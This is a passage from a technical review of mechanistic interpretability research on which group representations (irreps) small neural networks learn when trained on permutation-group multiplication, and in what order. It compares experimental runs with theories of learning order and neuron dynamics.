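Neither d² nor d³ can distinguish standard from standard-sign, because the two have the same dimension. Wu and colleagues propose measuring cost by the size of the smallest ρ-set instead. For standard, this set is the five corners of the four-dimensional tetrahedron. In standard-sign, an odd permutation also reverses each vector, so the set must include the five opposite vectors. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so standard needs 25 neurons and standard-sign needs 100.

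The size of an irrep's ρ-set is the best available explanation of how often networks learn it. The explanation comes from the mechanism that Wu and colleagues found in many of their trained networks. They report that the irreps' frequencies in the 50 runs follow the order of their ρ-set sizes, not the order of their dimensions. Set size also explains why 6d is absent, since it would need 400 neurons and the hidden layer has 128. Their ranking gives the first 5-dimensional irrep twelve vectors, but ten are enough, one for each pair of the five objects, which is the same number as for standard-sign.

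Neuron counts match the observed frequencies less well than that suggests. The second 5-dimensional irrep needs only 36 neurons, so it should be nearly as common as standard and much more common than standard-sign or the first 5-dimensional irrep. But Chughtai and colleagues describe standard-sign and the two 5-dimensional irreps as about equally common. A shortage of neurons should also matter less in a wider network, yet they saw no noticeable change in which irreps networks learned when they varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons. The transformers, which had 512 hidden neurons, fit the explanation better, since two of the four trained on S5 learned standard-sign instead of standard. But a circuit for 6d would also fit into 512 neurons, and none of the four learned it.

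The count of 100 for standard-sign is not a strict minimum either. Negating both vectors of a pair negates a neuron's input but leaves its output weights unchanged, so each neuron has a partner that is active when it is not. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. If the network keeps only one of each two partners, suitably chosen, the z/2 terms still cancel across the circuit because the five corners sum to zero. Every logit is then exactly half what it was, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so 50 neurons are enough. The first 5-dimensional irrep also has a larger ρ-set, of twelve vectors, that contains the opposite of each one. Halving the circuit for that set reduces it from 144 neurons to 72, fewer than the 100 that the set of ten needs. Standard still needs the fewest neurons of any faithful irrep in the table, but standard-sign now needs twice as many rather than four times as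 many.

### Four irreps of equal dimension in S6

S6 offers a cleaner test because four of its irreps (standard, standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b) have dimension 5, so dimension cannot rank them. The group's symmetry pairs one of the last two with standard and the other with standard-sign. Standard and its partner have a raw margin of 2 and a smallest ρ-set of 6 vectors, while standard-sign and its partner have a raw margin of 3 and a smallest ρ-set of 12. The larger margin therefore favours standard-sign and its partner, but the lower neuron count favours standard and its partner.

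If 5d-b is the partner of standard, the runs agree with the neuron counts. All four MLPs learned standard and 5d-b, while three learned standard-sign and two learned 5d-a. Of these four irreps, the transformers learned only 5d-b.

Yet the size of the ρ-set cannot fully explain which irreps networks learn. There are ten ways to split six objects into two groups of three, and S6 permutes them. One of its 9-dimensional irreps therefore has a ρ-set of only ten vectors, and a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 144 for standard-sign. But none of the eight S6 networks learned a 9-dimensional irrep, so dimension ranks these two irreps correctly and the ρ-set count of Wu and colleagues does not. The halved circuits would remove the conflict, since standard-sign would then need only 72 neurons, but no one has checked whether trained networks use them.

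## Whether smaller representations are learned first

In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. They dated both by tracking logit similarity throughout training. The network was still memorizing its training data when the sign irrep appeared. The standard irrep appeared during the long plateau that followed, almost 40,000 epochs before test accuracy began to rise.

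This order fits the idea that networks learn small irreps before large ones, which Chughtai and colleagues had expected under strong universality. They found that networks reliably learn the sign irrep first on S5, but that networks trained on other groups don't always learn smaller irreps first. In February 2026, Marchetti and colleagues derived an order of learning from the mathematics of training and presented it as a form of strong universality after all. Their theory explains why small irreps can have an advantage, but Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 runs follow it consistently only where the predicted advantage is large.

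### The order on S5

Sign also came first in the 50 S5 runs described earlier, where its average logit similarity rose early in training. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer's width, networks learned sign early even if they never generalized. Some narrow networks lost it late in training.

One network, trained with the same settings as the main one but a different seed, grokked twice, and its loss curve showed the order of learning. Its test loss first fell as the memorized solution faded and left a working circuit for the standard irrep. The loss then levelled off while a circuit for 5d-b formed, around epoch 100,000, and fell again as the rest of the memorized solution disappeared. The network added this 5-dimensional irrep when it already had a 4-dimensional one that could solve the task.

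For their 56 networks on seven groups, Chughtai and colleagues list each network's irreps in the order it learned them. (The table of final sets given earlier sorts them by dimension instead.) Here are the dimensions, in order of learning, for the MLPs trained on S5, S6 and A5:

| Seed | S5 | S6 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 1, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 4 |
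| 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 3, 4, 3 |

All four S5 transformers learned sign and then a 4-dimensional irrep, so all eight S5 networks went from lower to higher dimension. This is good evidence that sign comes first, but only weak evidence that smaller irreps are generally learned first. Only the first and third MLPs learned irreps of different dimensions after sign, and there is a one-in-six chance that both would follow the rule if the order were random. The S6 networks provide no further evidence for the rule, because all the irreps they learned after sign have dimension 5.

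### Exceptions in other groups

A5 has no sign irrep, so its runs test whether networks learn smaller irreps first when there is no sign irrep to learn. All four A5 MLPs learned a larger irrep before a smaller one. Two of them learned the 4-dimensional irrep before both 3-dimensional ones, and another learned the 5-dimensional irrep first. One A5 transformer also learned the 5-dimensional irrep before the two 3-dimensional ones, although that run had an unusually high test loss. The other three transformers each learned only irreps of the same dimension.

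C118, D59 and D61 have a one-dimensional sign irrep as well as their two-dimensional ones. Sixteen of the 24 networks trained on these groups learned the sign irrep, but only seven learned it first. Two C118 MLPs learned it seventh, while one D61 MLP learned it seventh and another eighth.

Some of these late positions may not reflect the order of learning, because the ends of the lists are probably in numerical order. Most of the MLPs' lists end in a run of ascending frequencies, such as 2, 20, 24, 28, 44, 56 in one C118 network. The last four frequencies ascend in 12 of the 16 MLPs trained on cyclic and dihedral groups; by chance, they would ascend in about one list in 24. Many of these late entries are the doubled frequencies described earlier. In both C118 MLPs, and in the D61 MLP with sign in eighth place, sign comes just before the ascending run and may belong to it.

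Other exceptions are harder to explain. In the remaining D61 MLP, the entries after sign are 28, 4, 18 and 30, so sign does not start an ascending run. One C118 transformer learned frequencies 37, 10 and 16, in that order, before sign.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks generally, but not always, learn lower-dimensional irreps first. They counted the lack of a strict order as further evidence against strong universality. They also wrote that networks with the same irreps may learn them in different orders. Their tables show no two networks that learned identical sets of irreps in different orders, but the order of some pairs of irreps does differ between networks. On A5, two MLPs learned the 4-dimensional irrep before 3d-a, and the other two learned it after.

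Symmetry makes 3d-a and 3d-b equally likely to come first on A5. But it never exchanges irreps of different dimensions, so it can't explain the reversals in order between the 3-dimensional and 4-dimensional irreps.

### Dormant and active neurons

Marchetti and colleagues study a more general task, in which a network multiplies k group elements (usually k = 2). They choose a list x with one entry per group element, and represent each element g by x with its entries rearranged according to g. If x contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this is the usual one-hot input. The network must output the list that represents the product. Training minimizes the squared error over every possible sequence of k elements.

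The network has one hidden layer, and its activation function is a polynomial of degree k, such as the square for two inputs. Its initial weights are random and extremely small. The theory describes the limit as these weights shrink to zero, using alternating gradient flows, a framework that Daniel Kunin and others introduced in 2025.

In this limit, each neuron is either dormant, with weights so close to zero that it barely affects the output, or active, with large weights that help determine the output. All neurons start dormant. With two inputs, a neuron's weights grow at a rate proportional to the square of their length, so they stay tiny for a long time and then grow abruptly.

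Training alternates between two phases:

1. In utility maximization, the active neurons stay almost still while each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would reduce the remaining error most. A neuron's utility is the average match between its output and the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce. The neurons with the highest utility become active next.
2. In cost minimization, the newly active neurons grow quickly and adjust together until they have reduced the error as far as they can. The loss drops sharply, and the slow phase starts again.

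The resulting loss curve looks like a staircase, with a plateau for each slow phase and a drop for each fast one. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the best direction for a dormant neuron always belongs to a single irrep (or to a pair of complex conjugate irreps, which a network with real weights learns together). Each step therefore adds one irrep or one such pair.

### The score that picks the next irrep

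Among the irreps that the network has not yet learned, the next one is the irrep with the highest score:

score(ρ) = ‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C · d)^((k−1)/2)

Here x̂[ρ] is the d by d matrix that the Fourier transform assigns to the irrep ρ, and ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is its operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 for one that differs from its complex conjugate. All the irreps of S5 are real.

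For two inputs, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Write p and q for the contributions of a and b to the neuron's input. The neuron computes (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q². If a is fixed and b runs through the group, ab takes every value exactly once. The entries of x add up to zero by assumption, so p² has no average match with the target. The same is true of q², which leaves only 2pq.
2. The Fourier transform splits the utility into one term for each irrep. The terms for irreps that the network has already learned cancel, because the active neurons already produce those parts of the target.
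3. The neuron has a fixed total length to divide among the irreps. An irrep that gets a share s of the squared length contributes in proportion to s^1.5. Dividing the length equally between two equally good irreps gives 2 × 0.5^1.5, or about 0.71 of the utility from putting it all into one. Concentrating on one irrep is therefore best.
4. That irrep's term is Cd times the trace of a product of three weight matrices and three copies of x̂[ρ]. Each copy of x̂[ρ] can enlarge the result by at most its operator norm, which gives the cube in the numerator. With a fixed total length, each weight matrix has a size proportional to 1/√(Cd). Together these factors give Cd / (Cd)^1.5 = 1/√(Cd).

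A larger dimension lowers the score because weights of the same length produce smaller matrices. The penalty grows with k because each extra input adds another weight matrix to the product.

### One-hot inputs and other encodings

With one-hot inputs, x̂[ρ] is the identity matrix for every irrep, so its operator norm is 1. Subtracting the average from x changes only the trivial irrep. On S5 the score is then 1/d^((k−1)/2). The last column below gives d²/119, the share of the initial squared error that an irrep removes once the network has fully learned it.

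| Irrep | Score, two inputs | Score, five inputs | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Standard and standard-sign | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 13.4% each |
| Both 5-dimensional irreps | 0.447 | 0.04 | 21.0% each |
| 6d | 0.408 | 0.028 | 30.3% |

Sign comes first and the 6-dimensional irrep comes last, even though sign removes the least error and the 6-dimensional irrep removes the most. The score measures what a single neuron can gain from an irrep, and a large irrep needs many neurons working together. The 6-dimensional irrep scores 18% below the 4-dimensional irreps with two inputs and 56% below them with five.

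Irreps of equal dimension have equal scores, so the scores do not determine whether standard or standard-sign is learned first. The theorem assumes that all scores differ, so with one-hot inputs it does not strictly cover S5 or the other six groups in the 2023 experiments, each of which has several irreps with equal scores.

The preference for small irreps depends on how the inputs encode the group, and a different encoding can reverse the order. Suppose x̂[ρ] is the identity matrix multiplied by the cube root of d. These multipliers are 1 for sign, 1.59 for the 4-dimensional irreps, 1.71 for the 5-dimensional ones and 1.82 for the 6-dimensional one. With two inputs, the score cubes each multiplier, which gives d, and then divides by √d, which leaves √d. The scores are 1, 2, 2.24 and 2.45, so the 6-dimensional irrep comes first and sign last.

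### Experiments by Marchetti and colleagues

The main experiment trained networks with a squared activation on two-input composition, for both abelian and non-abelian groups. The networks learned the irreps one at a time, in the order of the scores. But Marchetti and colleagues spaced out the strengths of the irreps in the encodings, and typically made the low-dimensional ones much stronger, because this produced clear steps more reliably. The experiment supports the scoring rule, but it cannot show that networks prefer small irreps when the encoding treats all irreps alike. An encoding that favoured a large irrep would be a stronger test of the rule.

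A second experiment trained networks on D3, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. It used one-hot inputs with the average subtracted, so the encoding gave no irrep an advantage. D3 has a sign irrep and one two-dimensional irrep. The networks learned sign first, and the delay between learning sign and learning the two-dimensional irrep increased as k rose from 2 to 5. This agrees with the theory, in which sign's score is 1.4 times the two-dimensional irrep's score at k = 2 and four times that score at k = 5.

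However, other settings changed along with k. The initial scale of the weights rose from 2 × 10⁻⁷ at k = 2 to 2 × 10⁻³ at k = 5, and the learning rate at k = 2 was half that of the other runs. Both settings affect how long a neuron stays dormant, so the growing delay does not isolate the effect of k. D3 also has only two non-trivial irreps, so there is little to predict about the order in which they are learned.

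Marchetti and colleagues also tested their proof's assumption that several neurons become active together and then stay with their irrep while they reduce the error. Neurons followed this pattern more closely when the initial weights were smaller. On a cyclic group, ReLU networks learned the irreps in a similar order to the polynomial networks. With two inputs, tanh networks seemed to learn several irreps at about the same time. The theory depends on the activation's squared term, which is missing from tanh's expansion around zero.

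### How well the theory fits the 2023 runs

The 2023 networks differ from those in the theory in almost every respect. They used ReLU units, initial weights of ordinary size, a classification loss and AdamW, and they trained on only 40% of the multiplication table. But their inputs were one-hot, so the scores can still be used to predict an order to compare with the published lists. The results table covers every network that learned its group's smallest non-trivial irrep and at least one larger one. For C118, "larger" means any irrep other than sign, because each frequency is a pair of complex conjugate irreps. The last column shows how many networks would have learned a smallest irrep first if each had learned the same irreps in random order.

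| Group | Score of smallest irrep relative to next one learned in these runs | Networks | Smallest irrep came first | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6 | 2.24 | 6 | 6 | 2.3 |
| S5 | 2.00 | 8 | 8 | 3.6 |
| C118, D59, D61 | 1.41 | 16 | 7 | 2.4 |
| A5 | 1.15 | 5 | 1 | 2.8 |

The order is most consistent where the theory predicts the largest advantage, which is the best support for the theory in the 2023 data. Marchetti and colleagues argue that the preference is hard to detect because it is subtle with two inputs. That is plausible for A5, where a 3-dimensional irrep scores only 15% higher than the 4-dimensional one. With initial weights of ordinary size, a random head start could outweigh such a small difference. He and colleagues analyse how initial weights affect which irrep a network learns.

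The support is limited because every row except A5 concerns the sign representation. The table therefore cannot show whether the advantage comes from low dimension or from something else about a simple two-way split. Some of the transformer runs may also be near-duplicates.

The timing on S5 fits the theory less well. Once a neuron points in the best direction, the time it needs to grow should be inversely proportional to its score. The standard representation should therefore take roughly twice as long as the sign representation, but in the main 2023 network it took about 200 times as long.

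Memorization is a likely reason for the difference. Once that network had memorized its training data, little training error remained to drive the growth of a standard circuit, so weight decay probably drove it instead. The theory has no such stage because its network trains on the entire table without weight decay.

### Does the theory establish strong universality?

Marchetti and colleagues write that their theory establishes a form of strong universality, in which networks learn irreps from lower to higher dimension. For networks that meet their assumptions and receive one-hot inputs, the theory gives a clear reason to expect that order, apart from ties. Chughtai and colleagues had less basis for their guess that networks would learn simple irreps first.

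This is weaker than the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues tested, which also requires networks to end up with the same irreps. In the theory, a wide enough network keeps learning until it has every irrep that the encoding contains, so the final set is always the same. The 2023 networks usually stopped after a few irreps, and on S5 they stopped at different sets, but the theory has no rule for when a network stops.

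The 2023 runs also show that networks do not always learn irreps in strict order of dimension under ordinary training, since all five A5 networks that learned irreps of different dimensions broke that order. The runs are compatible with the weaker claim that low dimension gives an irrep an advantage that other influences can outweigh.

### Neurons that agree before memorization

Later experiments have tracked irreps during training in other architectures. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 20 two-layer transformers on half of the S5 table and saved each network every 100 steps. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all input pairs with the same product, split the resulting 120 numbers by irrep in the usual way, and found the strongest irrep after dividing by d² to offset the advantage of large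 irreps.

The neurons counted as synchronized once at least 60% of them had the same strongest irrep and this lasted for 500 steps. In ten of the 20 networks, synchronization began before the network memorized its training data at step 900. In the other ten, it began after memorization but before grokking. If the grokking delay is the time a network needs to find the right directions, as Jeong and colleagues argue, half of these networks had made some progress before the delay began.

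These runs cannot test whether sign is learned first, because the measure ranks only irreps of dimension greater than one. The published results also don't identify which irrep the neurons synchronized on, so they give no order among the larger ones. Sign does seem to have been strong already at synchronization, when one-dimensional irreps held an average of 10% of the power in the S5 neurons' lists, although sign accounts for only one of the 119 directions left after subtracting the mean. In networks trained on D16, the 32 symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon, one-dimensional irreps held 49%, compared with 15% before training.

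The main computation may happen outside the first hidden layer. In an earlier network trained on modular addition, removing this layer lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. Sivasankar did not repeat that test on S5.

### Parity in language models

Parity also appears early in some language models that track permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. After each permutation, the model had to predict the product so far. They found that each trained model used one of two methods.

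Some models multiply neighbouring permutations, then multiply the resulting products, and so on through the layers. Others work out the parity of the answer in early layers and find the remaining information separately. During training, these models first learn to predict parity across all 100 positions and only then learn the exact permutation. In the first kind of model, accuracy on parity and on the exact permutation improves together. Li and colleagues closely examined one Pythia model of each kind on S5.

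Even for permutations, networks do not always learn parity first. With one-hot inputs, the score of Marchetti and colleagues would favour sign over the 4-dimensional irreps by a factor of 2⁹⁹ for a product of 100 permutations. But the score applies to a network with one hidden layer that must multiply all the elements at once. These language models have many layers and were also trained on every shorter product. They learned short sequences before long ones, so they never had to learn 100-element products from scratch.

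The method a model learned depended on its architecture and earlier training, and sometimes only on the order of the training data. In the S3 experiments, GPT-2 models divided about equally between the two methods. Pythia models usually learned parity separately when they started from random weights, but not after pretraining on ordinary text. When Li and colleagues trained models to predict parity before the main task, the models used parity separately, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have used the other method. Models that learned parity and the permutation together tended to reach a lower loss sooner and to handle longer sequences better than models that learned parity, the simplest feature, first.

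## Whether the initial weights decide the outcome

In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues suggested that a network's random initial weights might already contain "lottery tickets", components that start out well placed to learn a particular feature. If so, researchers could predict which irreps a network will learn before training it. In June 2026 He and colleagues proved a version of this idea for single neurons in a simplified network. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all the irreps and ends with one, and its starting weights determine which. Their experiments also found that larger irreps end up with more of the neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 runs on S5, where the largest irrep, 6d, never appeared.

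### Neurons that train independently

He and colleagues train their networks on the whole multiplication table with the usual classification loss. Each neuron squares its input, so a neuron with lists u, v and w adds w(c) · (u(a) + v(b))² to the logit of answer c.

Two restrictions make the mathematics manageable. Each list keeps a length of 1, so training can change only its direction. While the directions are changing, a small fixed factor scales down every neuron's output. In a second stage, the directions stay frozen and training only increases this factor, which makes the network's predictions more confident.

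When the network's outputs are small, it gives all answers nearly the same probability. The loss is then almost linear in the logits and falls as the right answer's logit rises above the average. Since the logits are sums over neurons, the loss splits into one term per neuron, and each neuron trains independently of the others.

Up to a constant factor, training increases a quantity that He and colleagues call the neuron's energy,

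Ω = the average of u(a)v(b)w(ab) over all pairs (a, b),

with the constant part of each list left out. The squares u(a)² and v(b)² drop out, as they did in the derivation of the learning-order score. For a group like S5, whose irreps are all real, the Fourier transform turns the energy into a separate term for each irrep:

Ω = Σ d · tr( ŵ[ρ]ᵀ v̂[ρ] û[ρ] ), summed over the non-trivial irreps ρ.

No term mixes two irreps. The irreps compete only because the weight vectors have fixed norms, so a neuron can put more weight on one irrep only by putting less on the others.

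### A single irrep and a matrix of rank one

The main theorem holds for every finite group. With probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single non-trivial irrep, or to an irrep and its complex conjugate if the two differ. The neuron's coefficient matrices for all other irreps shrink to zero.

The three surviving matrices, û, v̂ and ŵ, each have rank one, meaning that each is a column times a row. Each is also proportional to a product of the other two. For the standard irrep of S5, this reduces a 4 by 4 matrix with 16 free entries to two vectors of four numbers. Up to scale and sign, the neuron's lists are pᵀρ(a)r, rᵀρ(b)q and pᵀρ(c)q. Wu and colleagues had found this form in ReLU networks, and the theorem derives it from training, though for a different activation.

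The theorem does not explain why cosets appear. They arise because p and q come from a small ρ-set, but the energy is the same for any p, q and r of the right length. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, similarly proves that the peaks of a closely related energy are flat, so a neuron can move along them without changing its energy. Something later in training, or something specific to ReLU, must therefore select p and q from the ρ-set.

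He and colleagues checked the theorem on a non-commutative group of 21 elements that has two 3-dimensional irreps. Each of the 20 neurons they show concentrated on one irrep and its conjugate. The second singular value of the surviving matrices fell towards zero relative to the first, so these matrices approached rank one. The network reached 100% accuracy.

### Why mixtures do not last

The proof examines every point at which a neuron could stop moving and rules out all but one kind:

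1. The energy is negative, or it is zero and only the trivial irrep is left. Take the differences in squared norm between û, v̂ and ŵ for any one irrep. Over time, these differences are all multiplied by the same factor, which grows without limit if the energy stays negative. The fixed lengths make that impossible, so a neuron can end here only if the differences were exactly zero at the start. The zero-energy case leads to the same condition, which has probability zero.
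2. The energy is zero with a non-trivial irrep still present, or it is positive with several irreps or a rank above one. These points are saddles. Like a mountain pass, they slope upwards in at least one direction. He and colleagues prove that the starting points from which a neuron would end exactly at a saddle have zero volume, so a random start almost surely avoids them.
3. The energy is positive, with one irrep of rank one. Only these points remain.

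The energy levels show why mixtures are unstable. At a stopping point with positive energy, all the non-zero singular values must be equal, and the energy is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the sum of dimension times rank over the irreps present. A neuron with only the standard irrep, at rank one, has N = 4. Adding the sign irrep makes N = 5 and lowers the energy by 11%. Keeping the full 4 by 4 standard matrix instead makes N = 16 and gives half the energy of the rank-one neuron.

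This result is strong, but it describes a simplified training process. He et al. prove that the linear approximation of the loss stays accurate for any fixed length of training if the outputs are small enough, whereas the theorem describes the limit of endless training under the approximate loss. For non-commutative groups, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that the neurons together give the right answers, though He et al. observe that they do.

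### Two opposed effects of dimension

Dimension affects both how much energy an irrep can provide and how large its coefficients are at the start. To find the highest energy for an irrep of dimension d, let x be the one non-zero singular value of each coefficient matrix. In S5, a list of length 1 requires 120 · d · x² = 1, so x = 1/√(120d). The energy is d · x³, which equals

d / (120d)^1.5 = 1 / (120^1.5 · √d).

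The maximum therefore falls as d^(−1/2). He and colleagues derive the same bound, but in the next sentence they give the exponent as −3/2, which omits the factor d in front of the trace.

Tian reaches a matching result with a different definition of energy. Its peaks for real irreps have height |G|/(8d), where |G| is the number of elements in the group and d is the dimension of the irrep. For S5, this is 15 for the sign irrep and 2.5 for the 6-dimensional irrep. Tian's energy is quadratic in the match between a neuron's output and the target, so its factor of 1/d corresponds to 1/√d under the definition used here.

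The second effect favours large irreps, whose average share of a random list is d²/120. In terms of the coefficient matrix, that share is 120 · d · ‖û‖², where ‖û‖² is the sum of the squared entries of û. Setting the two equal gives an average of

‖û‖² = d/120²,

which is proportional to d. The table gives both effects for S5, relative to sign.

| Irrep | Highest energy | Squared coefficient norm at the start |
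|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 |
| Standard and standard-sign | 0.50 | 4 |
| Both 5-dimensional irreps | 0.45 | 5 |
| 6d | 0.41 | 6 |

A neuron's initial weights determine which peak it reaches by gradient ascent. Tian proves that the peaks of different irreps are not connected, so a neuron that reaches a low peak stays there instead of moving to the highest one, which belongs to the sign representation.

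He and colleagues measured the balance between the two effects in a wide network trained on S4, which has non-trivial irreps of dimension 1, 2, 3 and 3. A 3-dimensional irrep can reach only 58% of the sign irrep's energy. Even so, the proportion of neurons that settled on an irrep rose with its dimension. He and colleagues attribute this to higher-dimensional irreps starting with larger coefficients, an advantage that grows during training.

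Their explanation is plausible but unproven. The norm also overstates the advantage of large irreps, because the norm of a d by d matrix is spread over d singular values and only one of these survives. At the start, the average squared singular value is 1/120² for every irrep of S5. A large irrep benefits mainly because it has more singular values, so the largest tends to be bigger. He et al. list the distribution of irreps across neurons in groups with higher-dimensional irreps as an open problem.

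### Commutative groups and the strongest start

All complex irreps of a commutative group are one-dimensional, so differences in dimension can't affect the outcome. He et al. study commutative groups with an odd number of elements, and use the same list for both inputs because swapping the inputs doesn't change the result. They prove that a neuron is equally likely to settle on any non-trivial irrep.

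This result also applies where the symmetry argument for C113 does not. In addition modulo 15, the wave of frequency 5 repeats every 3 steps and the wave of frequency 1 repeats every 15, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. The two are still equally likely to be learned, because their coefficients start with the same random distribution and follow the same equations.

A very wide network of this kind contains every frequency in equal amounts. He et al. prove that it gives the right answer for every pair (a, b), but it also raises the scores of two wrong answers. Apart from a constant, the right answer a + b gets a score of 2, while the wrong answers 2a and 2b each get 1.

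The frequency a neuron ends with depends on the size and phase of its starting coefficients. The phase is the position of a wave's peak. When both inputs use the same list, a neuron works best if the phase of w is twice the phase of u. He et al. prove that if all the phases are already aligned in this way and the input and output coefficients have equal sizes, the neuron ends with the frequency that has the largest initial coefficient.

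The advantage compounds because an aligned coefficient initially grows at a rate proportional to its own square. If one frequency's coefficient starts 10% larger than another's, then by the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only tenfold, and the first is 11 times as large.

Real initial weights have random phases as well as random sizes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, treats the opposite case, in which all frequencies start with coefficients of the same size. The frequency with the smallest phase error then comes to dominate, because a poorly aligned coefficient grows slowly or shrinks until its phases align.

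The same paper also lets size and phase both vary. In a network trained on addition modulo 23, the researchers tracked every frequency within a single neuron, and the one that came to dominate had started with a fairly large coefficient and a small phase error. They also trained from a grid of starting sizes and phase errors, and growth was again greatest from large sizes and small errors. This is the closest test of the 2023 suggestion, which it supports for single neurons.

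### From neurons to whole networks

Predicting each neuron's irrep does not explain why networks with different seeds learn different sets of irreps. If the neurons settle on their irreps independently, a network with many neurons will contain almost the same mixture for every seed, just as large samples from one population look alike. A wide enough network will contain every irrep. The initial weights then determine which irrep each neuron learns but have almost no effect on which irreps the network learns as a whole.

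The 2023 networks were much more selective. If each of the 128 neurons in a C113 network had learned a random frequency independently of the others, about 50 of the 56 frequencies would have been present, but the four MLPs learned between 10 and 15. Either the neurons did not learn their frequencies independently, or later training removed most of the frequencies.

The ReLU is probably not the reason. In their modular-addition paper, He and colleagues also used AdamW to train a 512-neuron ReLU network on the full table for addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. That network had about 47 neurons per frequency, compared with about two in the C113 networks, and no unseen pairs to generalize to.

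The 2023 suggestion was about whole networks, and it still needs a direct test on S5. One could use the initial weights to predict an irrep for each neuron, then compare the predictions with the neurons after memorization and again at the end of training. This would show whether the final set of irreps depends on the initial weights or on what happens later.

### The same factor in two theories

For two one-hot inputs, the factor d to the power −1/2 also appears in the score that Marchetti and colleagues use to predict the order of learning, because both theories depend on how large the average of u(a)v(b)w(ab) can become for a neuron of fixed size. Their conclusions about dimension differ because they address different questions about the same landscape.

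Marchetti et al. study which irrep becomes active first. Peak height determines this timing and favours the sign irrep. He et al. instead study which peak each neuron eventually reaches. That depends on how many initial weight settings lead to each peak, which favoured the larger irreps in the S4 experiment.

Both can be right about the same network. A few neurons might learn the sign irrep and become active before the rest, while many more learn larger irreps later. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely partly fits this pattern. It learned the sign irrep early with only a few neurons, and the standard irrep much later with almost all the others.

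The theories also differ in how rigorously they are linked to ordinary gradient descent. Marchetti and colleagues use alternating gradient flows. According to *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), that framework is rigorously linked to ordinary training only for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler class, and is an approximation for other networks. The proof by He and colleagues applies to gradient flow itself, but with fixed-length weights and a simplified loss.

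### The missing 6-dimensional irrep

None of the 50 S5 runs in 2023 learned the 6d irrep, although it would have the largest share of neurons if neurons on S5 behaved as they did on S4. Even if all six non-trivial irreps were equally likely, a network with 128 neurons would have about 21 on 6d, and the chance of having none would be less than one in ten billion.

This does not refute the theorem, because the two groups of researchers trained their networks very differently:

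| | He and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues, S5 MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | square | ReLU |
| Training data | whole table | 40% of the table |
| Weights | fixed length while directions change | free to grow, with weight decay |
| Neurons | train independently | affect one another through the loss |
| Linear layers before the activation | one | two |
| Hidden layer | very wide | 128 neurons |

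Tian's work suggests why networks trained on partial data might not learn large irreps. A smaller training set distorts the energy landscape, and Tian proves that the peaks for an irrep of dimension d remain if the number of training examples is at least of order d² · |G| · log|G|. This threshold is 2.25 times as high for 6d as for a 4-dimensional irrep, and 36 times as high as for sign. A training set could therefore be large enough for standard but too small for 6d.

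This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other 2023 runs do not follow the formula. By the formula, the 5-dimensional irrep of A5 needs a slightly larger share of its group's table than 6d does, yet three of the eight A5 networks learned it. The 9-dimensional irreps of S6 need only about half the share that 6d needs, but no network learned either of them. All these networks trained on 40% of their group's table. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary, and it applies to networks that square their inputs.

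Interaction between neurons is another possible explanation. Once the outputs are no longer small, each neuron's training signal depends on what the other neurons already compute. Tian proves that under squared error this drives neurons towards missing irreps. When a network has learned only some irreps, the modified energy has peaks only for the rest. This should make the network more likely to learn 6d, because a network trained on squared error must reproduce the target exactly, which requires every irrep.

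The 2023 networks used a classification loss. Two irreps can bring this loss close to zero, so very little error remains to push neurons towards a third. The hidden layer was also too narrow for a complete ρ-set circuit for 6d. A few isolated 6d neurons would mostly add unwanted terms to the logits, and weight decay would tend to shrink them.

Networks can drop an irrep after learning it, as some narrow ones did with sign. The modular-addition paper also shows weight decay removing weaker frequencies during grokking, in a network trained on 75% of the table. But the affected neurons each kept their strongest frequency, so this does not show that weight decay can remove an irrep from a whole network. Width does not fully explain the missing irreps either, since the wider S5 transformers also lacked 6d.

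The best evidence that training conditions matter comes from the S5 networks of Morwani and colleagues, in which larger irreps took up more neurons, as they did in the S4 networks of He and colleagues. Those networks differ from the 2023 ones in several ways, so finding the condition that excludes the 6d irrep would require changing one setting at a time.

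## Whether the task alone fixes the outcome

In November 2026 Jeong and colleagues argued that the multiplication table largely determines where training ends, regardless of the random seed. They compute a small subspace of the embeddings from the table alone, and describe the grokking delay as the time a network takes to find it. Networks that start in this subspace generalize hundreds of times sooner. But of the 20 S5 networks they trained normally, eight ended with roughly half of their embeddings outside it. The table therefore identifies a solution that works well, but ordinary training doesn't always reach it.

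### The right subspace

An irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of the 120 directions in which an embedding of S5 can vary, so every set of irreps has its own subspace. Jeong and colleagues call a subspace "right" if it meets two conditions:

1. Faithfulness. The irreps in the set must together distinguish all the group's elements. The elements that every irrep in the set maps to the identity matrix form the set's kernel, which must therefore contain only the identity. Sign fails this condition because its kernel is A5, the 60 even permutations.
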